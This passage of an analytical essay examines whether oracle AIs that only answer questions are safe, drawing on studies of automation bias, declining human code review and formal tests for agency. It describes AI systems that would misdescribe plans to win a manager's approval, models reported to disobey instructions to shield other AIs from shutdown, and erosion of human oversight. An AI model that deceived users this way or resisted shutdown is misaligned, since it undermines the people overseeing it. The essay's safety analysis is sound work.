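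A more detailed question settles more of the choices. If the manager adds that nobody's hours may change, and eight plans survive, her request has settled seven of the ten choices. If she asks for the plan with the shortest average wait, only one survives, unless there is a tie, and her request settles all ten, provided the planner checks all 1,024 plans. If it checks a hundred and reports the best of those, the way it picked the hundred again affects the answer. At the other extreme, "How should we run the clinic?" leaves all ten choices to the planner.

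The count is a rough guide because it depends on how someone lists the plans. Adding an eleventh decision, whether to print the posters in blue or green, would double the totals to 2,048 and 128 and raise the planner's count from six choices to seven, although nothing important would have changed. The count also treats all choices as equal, even though a single choice about the walk-in hour might threaten the manager's control when six choices about ink would not.

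### Chance, habit and a consistent lean

The manager could also write the 64 plans on slips of paper and draw one from a hat. The draw would settle six binary choices, as many as the planner did, and nobody would think the hat had a goal. So the objection shows that an open question leaves room for a goal other than the manager's, but we can't tell from the number of choices left open whether there is such a goal.

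A series of picks is more informative. Suppose half of the 64 plans include buying an extra module from the company that makes the oracle, and twenty similar clinics ask the same question. If the plans were drawn from a hat, about ten clinics would be advised to buy the module. The chance that all twenty would be is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. *Safety from Honesty* offers a general version of this test. It accepts that intention is hard to be sure of, but says that intention leaves a statistical trace because it reliably produces outcomes that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach.

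Twenty recommendations for the module would rule out chance, but they wouldn't quite show that the AI has a goal. A program might check the plans in a fixed order and stop at the first one that meets the target. If the plans with the module happened to come early, it would recommend the module to every clinic. A language model might also recommend it without having a goal, for example because it learned from thousands of consultants' reports that end by recommending software.

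One way to tell a habit from a goal is to change the starting point. *Safety from Honesty* gives a toy example in which predictions can nudge a position left or right along a line. Steering toward a target means pushing the position toward it from either side, whereas a bias pushes in the same direction from everywhere. In the clinic, an oracle that always recommends more receptionist hours may just have a habit. If it recommends thirty hours a week both to a clinic that has twenty and to one that has forty, and waiting times don't explain why, it looks as though something is aiming at thirty.

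The same test works for the module. If the clinics forbid the purchase, a planner with a fixed order moves on to the next plan in its list. If the module's next recommendations include a paid training course from the same company, and then advice to relax the purchasing rules, habit is a poor explanation. A tester can do all this without looking inside the system, but the test needs many comparable cases, and a capable system hiding an aim might behave well while being tested. *Safety from Honesty* supplies the theory but doesn't report trying such a test on real models.

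Even if the oracle clearly has an aim, that aim might have come from a person. If the company had told the oracle to promote its products, the goal would have come from someone at the company, not from the person asking. The reply would then be literally true, but it wouldn't reassure the manager.

Bengio thinks that today's chatbots already have some goals that no user requested. In the interview, he traced these goals to both main stages of training. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which he thinks passes on human drives such as self-preservation. They then learn through rewards to produce responses that people like. His evidence includes experiments in which models disobeyed their instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. *AI Safety* makes the same argument and says it is hard to explain this behaviour as a way of achieving a user's goal.

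These experiments don't show that a chatbot asked about waiting times will slant its answer. Bengio also said that nobody, himself included, could be certain that the companies' current remedies would fail. But the experiments make it risky to assume that a chatbot adds no goals of its own to what the user leaves unsaid. That assumption would be safer for a predictor produced by consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a model's deployed answers never influence which model is selected.

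Designers can also fill the gap openly. *Safety from Honesty* requires the surrounding code to use explicit, audited criteria whenever it chooses between candidate outputs. In the clinic's case, a line of code could pick the cheapest of the 64 plans that meet the target, or the one that changes the fewest shifts. The manager could read that line, object to it and have it changed. The planner's six choices would then follow from a rule that people had written down, and the reply would be much stronger.

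A rule like this is easy to apply to 1,024 plans because a computer can score every one. With sixty yes-or-no decisions there would be more than a billion billion plans, so something would have to propose a shortlist first. A trained policy could do that, but the manager could not tell from its code why it had left some plans out.

So the disagreement is over how much of the choice the question leaves open and what determines the rest. If the manager asks which of two rotas gives the shorter wait, an accurate oracle has nothing to choose, because only one answer is right. If she asks how to run the clinic and follows the answer, she has chosen very little, and it matters a good deal whether the rest came from a rule she could read, chance, habit, or a steady aim at something she never asked for.

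## The reply that human judgement filters out bad answers

Defenders of oracles can reply to the actuator argument that the clinic manager, unlike a motor, is able to refuse. A motor can jam or burn out, but it can't reject a command as a bad idea. If the oracle recommends that the receptionist work through lunch, the manager can think of the receptionist and leave the rota alone. On this view, her power to refuse makes her a decider, and software whose answers go through a decider only gives advice.

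The reply claims that the manager isn't an actuator, because she chooses whether to act. It also claims that her choosing keeps the clinic safe, because she rejects bad answers. Either claim can be true without the other. A manager who turned down every plan that meant more paperwork would be choosing, but she could still approve harmful plans that involved none.

### The arithmetic of screening

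Screening means that a person checks the answers and refuses to carry out those she judges bad. Suppose a question-answering AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are bad. A careful checker refuses 80% of the bad answers and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. She stops 16 bad answers, lets 4 through and refuses 49 good ones. About 1 in 234 of the 935 answers she carries out is bad, compared with 1 in 50 before screening.

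Another checker can't tell good answers from bad and refuses 5% of each. Like the careful checker, she refuses 49 good answers, but she stops only 1 bad one and lets 19 through. Of the 950 answers she carries out, 1 in 50 is bad, the same proportion as before she checked them. Someone who counted only refusals would see 65 from the careful checker and 50 from this one, and might think them about equally strict.

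In general, let b be the share of answers that are bad, h the share of bad answers that the checker refuses, and f the share of good answers that she refuses. Then the share of bad answers among those she carries out is

b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

If h and f are equal, the terms for refusal cancel and the result is b. A checker like that is much like a motor with a loose wire that drops one command in twenty, whatever the command. A person's refusals therefore distinguish her from an unreliable actuator only if they depend on the answer's content.

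Even the careful checker gives up 49 good answers to stop 16 bad ones, so her checking is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more than about three times as much harm as a good answer does good. That is easy to believe in a clinic where a good answer saves a few minutes and a bad one could send an urgent patient home.

### How often people refuse wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both kinds of refusal. They gave people seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could open a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some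 puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use a chatbot and 121 could not. Those with the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The people with a chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77 against 65 out of 100), although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

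Participants were better at checking the AI's answers when they received pay and feedback. In the third experiment, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They refused 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback, and they also refused fewer of its right ones. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. A time limit seemed to have the opposite effect. In the second experiment, participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 67.4% of the right answers and 72.3% of the wrong ones, so they did not refuse wrong answers more often than right ones. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence, however, that the limit changed how selective people were.

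The table below applies some of these rates to the 1,000 answers, alongside the two invented checkers.

| Checker | Refuses of bad answers | Refuses of good answers | Bad answers carried out, of 20 | Good answers lost, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (invented) | 80% | 5% | 4 | 49 |
| Can't tell them apart (invented) | 5% | 5% | 19 | 49 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 16 | 72 |
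| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 16 | 122 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 12 | 76 |

The participants in all three rows are closer to the checker who can't tell the answers apart than to the careful one. Their results probably also overstate how well people check answers in practice, because about half of the chatbot's answers in the experiments were wrong, and people who see one wrong answer in fifty may well be less alert. On the other hand, the puzzles were designed to trick people, the volunteers had a few cents at stake, and a clinic manager knows much more about clinics than most people know about logic puzzles.

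Expertise helps people filter out bad answers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

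When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers still rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, so they rejected at least that share of the wrong suggestions. They did a little better than the puzzle-solvers who were working for money, and they were professionals doing their own job. But no patient was waiting for the result, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which is a lot for a product that a hospital would buy.

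Radiologists look at images, whereas a chatbot offers an argument, which might be easier or harder to resist. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial that gave some AI-trained doctors erroneous recommendations from a language model and others error-free ones. The doctors could choose whether to use the model. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants and a start date in June 2025. Because both groups had access to the model, the trial compares bad advice with good advice but doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone.

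Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which doctors using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised their chances of a right decision tenfold, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

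None of these professionals was treating a real patient, but one simulation did try to make the stakes feel real. Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* reports on an experiment about drone strikes, in which researchers first showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a strike. Interviews afterwards indicated that participants took their decisions seriously, but they still trusted the AI too much. Wanting to be right doesn't seem to be enough to filter out bad answers, although the report doesn't indicate that any participant was a military officer with a real target.

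### Following and ignoring good advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent trial of advice-taking, with 2,302 people from a representative British sample. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of the control group.

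People didn't become much more cautious when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used AI models to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People still reported following more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes. When people described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. Participants were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, the opposite of what you'd expect if they were screening for plausibility. The researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was, so something else about those conversations could explain this result.

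The trial leaves a large gap on whether people screen out bad advice, though, because participants received hardly any. A separate model checked every message before the participant saw it and replaced those it flagged as harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Those who followed the advice were therefore mostly following good advice. The figures are also self-reported, and they count people who fully meant to follow the advice but never got round to it as not having followed it, the same as people who considered it and rejected it. The sample was of the general public, so the trial is weak evidence about how a cardiologist or an engineer would treat advice in her own field.

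Experts often err in the other direction, by failing to use good answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which some doctors had a language model along with their usual resources and others had only the usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors each had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only the usual resources. Doctors who copied the model's answers would have done much better than those who used their own judgement.

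It isn't certain that the doctors rejected good answers. Some may have asked the model vague questions and got vague replies, which wouldn't count against their judgement of the replies. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites somewhat more encouraging later work, including a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting that the benefits are larger when doctors are also trained in AI.

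Experience seems to matter here as well. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not that of specialists. The specialists may have ignored the lists or already thought of everything on them. The less experienced doctors lost much of their gain when the model's output was biased.

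Some people distrust an answer just because of where it came from. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study on computer security in which participants trusted identical advice less when the researchers attributed it to an AI system than when they attributed it to a human adviser. This distrust would be a poor filter, because good and bad advice from an AI carry the same label.

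These studies support the reply's first claim, that the person makes the decision, but weaken its second, that the person filters out bad answers. A doctor who is shown a better diagnosis and writes down her own is plainly not the model's actuator. But she is rejecting good answers, like the 49 that the careful checker throws away.

### Answers that people have to take on faith

A person can filter out bad answers only if she has something to check them against, and she would have almost nothing in Yudkowsky's two examples, Deep Blue's pawn move and the protein that cures cancer. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he expected that after a dozen answers "you'd have to take on faith", designers would require plans to be understandable, and that other things would then start to go wrong. Under that requirement, the AI is rewarded for explanations that people accept, and these can leave out the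 real reason for the plan.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an oracle says that a 300-digit number is the product of two particular primes, anyone with a computer can multiply them in a moment. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, credits Bostrom with this point and with the suggestion that people can check a random sample when checking every answer takes a lot of work. A sample is a good way to estimate how reliable the oracle is, but it does much less to stop particular mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 answers are bad, someone who sends a random 50 to a laboratory will find one bad answer on average, leaving the other 19 among the 950 she didn't send.

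The clinic manager can check most of the answers she gets. She knows whether the receptionist will mind, and if the oracle forecasts an average wait of 19 minutes, she can try the plan for two weeks and measure the wait. But with a trial, as with making the protein in a laboratory, she has to carry out the answer to check it. That does little harm with a rota she can change back. It is much worse with a plan that can only be carried out once, such as releasing an organism or selling a business.

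She also checks the oracle's description of the plan. Gwern cites Armstrong's warning that the summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people, or present the suggestion in the most attractive light. If she reads "combine the two morning sessions" with no mention that this closes the walk-in hour, she can't weigh that loss when she judges the plan.

Some of the best evidence that people consider the reasons given for an answer comes from a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026). People seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. But a wrong answer can come with a good argument. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing clinicians the reasons for an AI's output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase their trust in incorrect recommendations. The review also reports that people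 defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. If so, human judgement is the weakest check on Yudkowsky's kind of answer, where the oracle's knowledge most exceeds its users'.

An oracle can also change the mind of the person checking its answers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Experts who had practised with a coaching tool could match an AI that was limited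 to human writing speed and length.

A manager who objects to a plan and asks the system to defend it may therefore find that it argues better than anyone she has met. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion in text conversations, with experts as the persuaders. The experiments don't show how well an expert resists an AI in her own field, or whether someone who has changed her opinion goes on to change a rota. The systems were also instructed to persuade. An oracle would raise the same worry without that instruction if it chose its answers to win acceptance.

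### Speed, cost and the shrinking check

Even a person who is good at checking answers may not have time to do it. Gwern's main argument for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a programmer needs four hours to write a software change, and a colleague needs one hour to review it. If an AI writes the change in ten minutes, the whole process drops from 300 minutes to 70, of which the review takes 60. A faster AI could then save at most ten more minutes, while dropping the review would save an hour.

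The check also loses value as the answers improve. With 20 bad answers in 1,000, the careful checker stopped 16 of them but also rejected 49 good ones. If a better oracle gives only 1 bad answer in 1,000, she stops 0.8 of a bad answer on average and still rejects about 50 good ones. Her work is then worthwhile only if a bad answer does more than 60 times as much harm as a good one does good, compared with about three times before. A disastrous answer would do far more harm than that, but disasters rarely show up in monthly figures, so a manager looking at those figures could reasonably conclude that the checker is a waste of money.

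Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less the more they use it and the more they trust it. If 2% of the answers are bad, about 36% of new users (0.98⁵⁰) would get no bad answers in their first fifty, and many of them would stop checking.

Gwern's clearest example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer did most of the playing, though people still added a good deal by picking among its suggestions. By about 2007, he writes, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing computer could exploit, even slips like clicking on the wrong square. The people now mostly prepare opening moves. He describes a similar drift in the American drone programme, where the air force struggled to find enough pilots and there were signs that operational pressure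 was leading the remaining ones to give approval without real scrutiny. Losing the human check did no practical harm in chess, because the human had become the weaker player, but a person overseeing a drone may know things about a target that the software doesn't.

Gwern allows that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow all this down. There is now good evidence of how far it has gone in one industry. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) accepted per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about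 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

Code review is almost exactly the kind of screening the reply describes, since a colleague reads a proposed change, or pull request, and can refuse it. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

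Suppose that human reviewers catch 80% of the bad changes they look at, and that bad changes are as likely as any others to be reviewed. Out of 20 bad changes, reviewers would have caught about 14 before and would catch about 11 now. If they read carefully only when they leave a comment, the numbers fall to 6 and 3. Both estimates are rough, because reviewers may pick out the riskiest changes, and they may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding no problems.

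The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed declined slightly, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects, service failures and maintenance problems. Perhaps the human reviews had never caught much, or perhaps the AI reviewers caught what the humans no longer did. Either explanation would be good news for the company but would weaken the reply, because something other than human review would be filtering out the bad changes. This is also only one company, and it probably moved faster than most because it had plenty of money for AI tools and an explicit target.

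Some developers want to remove the human check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes a rule from the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others in the same debate insist that humans "own the merge button", the control that accepts a change. The developers surveyed in *Level Up!* complained of more and larger changes and of pressure to produce, which can tire reviewers and lead to skipped reviews. Those who used AI reviewers did not find it easier to keep up than those who didn't.

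The evidence is thinner outside software. In most places, a doctor still signs the prescription. The trials described above gave doctors up to an hour for six cases, so they measured how well doctors check answers when they have time, not when they have twice as many patients waiting.

### A veto that nobody uses

A reviewer who has approved every answer could still refuse one. Whether this makes her a filter depends partly on why she has never refused. Imagine two clinic managers who have each carried out 500 of an AI's answers without refusing any. The first would have refused a plan to close the walk-in hour, but no such plan came up. The second would have carried it out without a thought. Only the first was screening the answers, even though the two managers' records and clinics are identical.

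The record is informative if we know how many of the answers were bad. If 2% were, each manager has let about ten bad answers through, and nobody can defend the managers by saying that nothing objectionable came up. If we don't know, somebody can test the managers by planting answers known to be bad, as Shaw and Nave did and as Dratsch and colleagues did. A manager who carries out all of 20 planted answers very probably refuses fewer than one in seven answers of that sort. If she refused one in seven, the chance of her carrying out all 20 would be (6/7)²⁰, or under 5%. The test covers only the kinds of mistake that the tester thought of, and nobody can ethically plant a plan that would kill people if the manager followed it.

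An unused veto can also change the answers. The agent with a text window recommended reminder calls instead of the reorganisation because it took account of the manager's readiness to refuse, although she never refused anything. The planning oracle takes no account of that readiness, so her veto has no effect on it until she uses it. But a system that anticipates her refusal can avoid it either by offering a better plan or by describing the same plan more persuasively, and she may not be able to tell which it has done.

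Software can also refuse an answer because of its content. The AI reviewers at the software company do, and so would the filter that Bengio and colleagues want to put in front of their Scientist AI. If a motor had such a filter wired in front of it, nobody would call the motor a decider. So the reply can't rest on the ability to refuse, even selectively. Unlike the filter, the manager has concerns of her own, about the receptionist, the budget and the patients who can't use a telephone, and she can bring them to a plan that nobody anticipated. She can use them even on answers she can't verify. A hospital director who doesn't know whether a protein will fold as the oracle predicts can still refuse to make it because it would cost too much.

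This gives the reply some protection against Yudkowsky's point about faith, but only if she actually uses those concerns. The two sides therefore disagree about how often people depart from an oracle's answers and on what grounds, both of which can be observed. Frequency alone is a poor guide, because a manager who refuses only one plan in a hundred, on the grounds that it would turn away homeless patients, is running the clinic, while one who ignores a third of the plans because she is busy is just an unreliable actuator. To tell which description fits a particular manager, one could record the answers she didn't follow, her reasons, and what happened when she did follow an answer. Most studies so far record which answers people didn't follow but leave out their reasons.

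## The reply that an answer is not an action

Suppose the clinic manager stops screening and carries out everything the oracle recommends. Defenders of oracles can still answer the actuator argument without relying on her judgement. They argue that an agent is worrying because it selects its outputs in order to bring something about. The manager acts only after the software has picked its answer, so her obedience can greatly increase the answer's effects, but it can't change why the software picked it.

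The user mattmacdermott made this reply in the 2025 LessWrong exchange about the Scientist AI. He was answering the strong claim that an oracle whose answers anyone uses is as much an agent as any other system. He wrote that a powerful agent is worrying because it picks its outputs to bring about particular results that are hard to prevent. To do that, a system has to fit its outputs to whatever you are going to do with them. An oracle picks its answers by a criterion such as truth, which stays the same whatever you do next, so people who respond differently to the same answer get different results. He assumed that the oracle worked as specified, and he left aside self-fulfilling predictions, which come true because people hear them.

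### Three rules for picking an answer

A selection rule is the standard by which a system picks one output over the others, and software that only answers questions could follow any of several. For example, it might have to choose between two plans for the clinic, each of which saves time only if the manager carries it out (the numbers here are invented). Plan A reorganises the whole morning and would save patients 100 hours of waiting a week, but there is only a 10% chance that she would carry it out. Plan B adds reminder calls and would save 60 hours a week, with a 90% chance that she would make the calls.

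Under a truth rule, the system gives the answer most likely to be correct. If the manager asks how many hours each plan would save if she followed it, the system reports 100 for A and 60 for B. If she asks how likely she is to follow A, it reports 10%. None of these numbers is a recommendation, and a manager who wanted to keep patients waiting could use the same forecasts to pick the worse plan.

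Arbital's planning oracle uses the plan rule, which ranks plans by E[U | do(plan), humans obey]. If U is the number of hours saved, plan A scores 100 and plan B scores 60, so the system recommends A.

Under the influence rule, the system ranks its outputs by E[U | do(plan)], as an ordinary agent with a text window would, and doesn't assume that she obeys. Now A scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 and B scores 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the system recommends B. This saves the clinic 54 hours a week on average, compared with 10 if it recommended A. But the system also chooses how to describe a plan. Suppose that calling the reorganisation "a small change to the booking template" would raise the chance of her going along with it to 80%. Plan A with that false description scores 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is higher than the score for B described honestly, so the system recommends A and misdescribes it.

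An honest explanation that raised the chance to 80% would also have scored 80. The influence rule has no term for honesty, so the most effective wording scores highest. A deceived manager might find out and stop listening, but the rule counts that loss only if it falls within the period the system forecasts. If she would find out in a month and the system forecasts only a week ahead, the loss doesn't lower the deceptive answer's score.

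Mattmacdermott's remark about trying to prevent outcomes is easiest to understand with a contrary manager, who always carries out whichever plan the system doesn't recommend. Under the plan rule, the system recommends A, she does B, and the clinic saves 60 hours, so her resistance changes the outcome. Under the influence rule, the system recommends B so that she will do A, and the clinic saves 100 hours. If an influence-rule system can predict her resistance, it just takes it into account when choosing what to recommend.

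### A text window doesn't change the rule

The misdescription of plan A is only text on a screen, but the system picked it because of what it would make the manager do. This is why Arbital calls such a system's text its "motor channel", and lists limiting the AI to a text window, with nothing else changed, among the proposals that would fail. Even if people use the AI in a larger process that pauses for human approval, the AI itself is still designed as a pure agent.

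So the fact that an oracle only writes does not support the reply, which would still hold if the oracle could move things. Suppose a device turns a pointer on a dial to show how many patients to expect tomorrow. It moves a physical object, but if it sets the pointer to the best forecast, it follows the truth rule, and nobody would worry about its aims.

### When the true answer is a plan

The truth rule and the plan rule sometimes give the same answer, though they differ on the clinic's forecasts. Suppose the manager asks, "Which of these plans would save the most hours if we followed it?" The true answer is A, which the plan rule also recommends. The two rules agree here because the manager has asked for the plans to be ranked by their results.

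The LessWrong commenter who brought up people putting an oracle's code straight into a robot also wondered whether an oracle trained for truth could exert "optimization pressure" on the world when people use it this way, meaning that it would push the world towards a particular state. It seems that it could. Say a hospital pharmacy asks which program would make its robot sort the most boxes in an hour. Very few of the programs the robot could run sort boxes quickly, and the true answer is the fastest one. To find it, the system has to compare programs by their effects on the boxes, much as an agent would. If the fastest program also observes the shelves, forecasts and chooses, the oracle has given the pharmacy an agent just by answering truthfully.

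A defender of the reply can still make a narrower claim, that an oracle following the truth rule isn't steering the technician. Suppose she refuses to load any program that she can't follow. Under the truth rule, the system gives her the same program anyway, and she refuses it. Under the influence rule, it might give her a slower program that she would accept, or add reassuring comments that don't match what the code does. But a program given under the truth rule can still be dangerous. The fastest one may send the robot through a corridor where nurses walk, because the question mentioned boxes but not nurses.

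Mattmacdermott conceded that you could get more agency out of an oracle by asking it for plans, or by connecting it to the world through a scaffold that feeds back what happens. He thought a scaffold could easily produce dangerous agency but found plans "much less" worrying. He offered to argue for this in a separate comment, and the person he was talking to thought the claim plausible but not certain. One argument in his favour, from the clinic example, is that a system following the plan rule gains nothing by misdescribing a plan.

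But a plan can be harmful even if the system describes it honestly. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, written partly as a dialogue, discusses an oracle that produces a plan to cure cancer. One speaker argues that the hard part is finding a plan that cures cancer without being hostile to human values. Harder tasks need more powerful plans, and it is difficult to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the catastrophic ones. In the clinic, a plan C might save 130 hours by turning away everyone without an appointment. If hours saved are the only measure, the plan rule ranks C above A, even if the system never tries to persuade anyone. The danger is greatest with an obedient manager, who would carry out C.

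The dialogue also discusses training the oracle to give only "reasonable seeming plans". Its narrator isn't sure this would help, since the oracle might then give deceptive plans. The clinic's arithmetic shows how this could happen. Developers who reward plans for seeming reasonable are rewarding them for how people react, which the plan rule left out. This training would push a planning oracle some way towards the influence rule.

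### Changing the effects and watching the answer

The rules differ in whether an answer depends on its own effects, which can be tested formally. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a plug would, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. One of the paper's six authors is a Matt MacDermott, presumably the person behind the username, so the paper and the comment are probably not independent support for each other.

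Their main example is a mouse on ice. Three times in four, the mouse ends up on the side it heads for, and nine times in ten, the cheese is on the right, so the mouse heads right. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slid to the side opposite the one it headed for, a mouse that had learned this would head left.

A good forecaster also gives different answers when the world changes, so the tester then cuts the output off from its effects, makes sure the system can learn of this, and checks whether its answers still respond to other changes. Kenton and colleagues count an output as a decision only if its response disappears once it has no effect. The mouse would stop adjusting to the position of the cheese if its choice no longer affected where it ended up. A forecast of March waiting times should change with the flu season whether or not anyone reads it.

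Their procedure can be applied to the clinic, though they don't discuss planning oracles. In the table below, the system always knows about the change, and all descriptions are honest. Under the truth rule, the system answers the question "What would A and B each save if we followed them?"

| What the tester changes | Truth rule | Plan rule | Influence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 and 60 hours | A | B |
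| The manager's chance of following A rises to 70% | 100 and 60 hours | A | A |
| A would save only 40 hours | 40 and 60 hours | B | B |
| B would save only 10 hours | 100 and 10 hours | A | A |
| A would save only 40 hours, and nobody reads the answer | 40 and 60 hours | B | No reason to prefer either |
| B would save only 10 hours, and nobody reads the answer | 100 and 10 hours | A | No reason to prefer either |

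The influence rule behaves like the mouse. Its recommendation changes with the manager's willingness and what B would save, but stops changing once nobody reads the answers. Under the test, its answers therefore count as decisions aimed at saving hours. The truth rule's forecasts keep changing even when nobody reads them, so they aren't decisions of that kind.

The plan rule switches its recommendation from A to B when A gets worse, which looks like an agent's behaviour, but it makes the same switch when nobody is reading. By this test, the system is aiming at a calculated score, the hours saved in an imagined clinic where everybody obeys, rather than the hours saved in the real clinic. If the tester includes that score as a variable, the plan rule's recommendations count as decisions after all. In the same way, a truth-telling oracle could count as an agent whose only aim is accuracy. Kenton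 and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes.

### How the manager's reactions get back in

If a planning oracle's score is calculated from the wrong records, the plan rule can turn into the influence rule. Kenton and colleagues found this problem in a proposal for recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media. The proposal responded to the worry that a recommender rewarded for clicks might nudge people towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. It would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the user's real clicks. But developers commonly build such a model from past clicks. How people react to recommendations then shapes the model, which shapes what the system recommends, so the system again influences people in a goal-directed way.

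In the clinic, suppose the developers estimate what each plan saves from the records of similar clinics where the software recommended it. The software recommended A a hundred times and ten managers carried it out, so the average saving in the records is 10 hours. The average is 54 for B and 80 for A with the misleading description. A system that picks the plan with the highest recorded saving will therefore pick A with the misleading description, even though its code has no term for obedience. The developers could use only the records of managers who carried a plan out, but those managers may run unusually well-organised clinics, which would bias the estimates in a different way.

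The test also applies to a common design in reinforcement learning, the training of software by reward. In an actor-critic system, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action would bring and is scored in training only on its accuracy. The other component, the actor, takes the action that the critic rates highest. This closely resembles an oracle with an obedient manager. Kenton and colleagues warn against a diagram of the system that treats only the critic as an agent, because it would suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the world, when in practice it clearly is. Their warning supports the weak claim, that an oracle and a person can together be an agent, but Mattmacdermott's reply addressed only the strong claim.

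### Objections to the test

The test is hard to apply to software that has stopped learning. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so by this definition it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because their behaviour is fixed once training is over. The agent, if there is one, includes the training.

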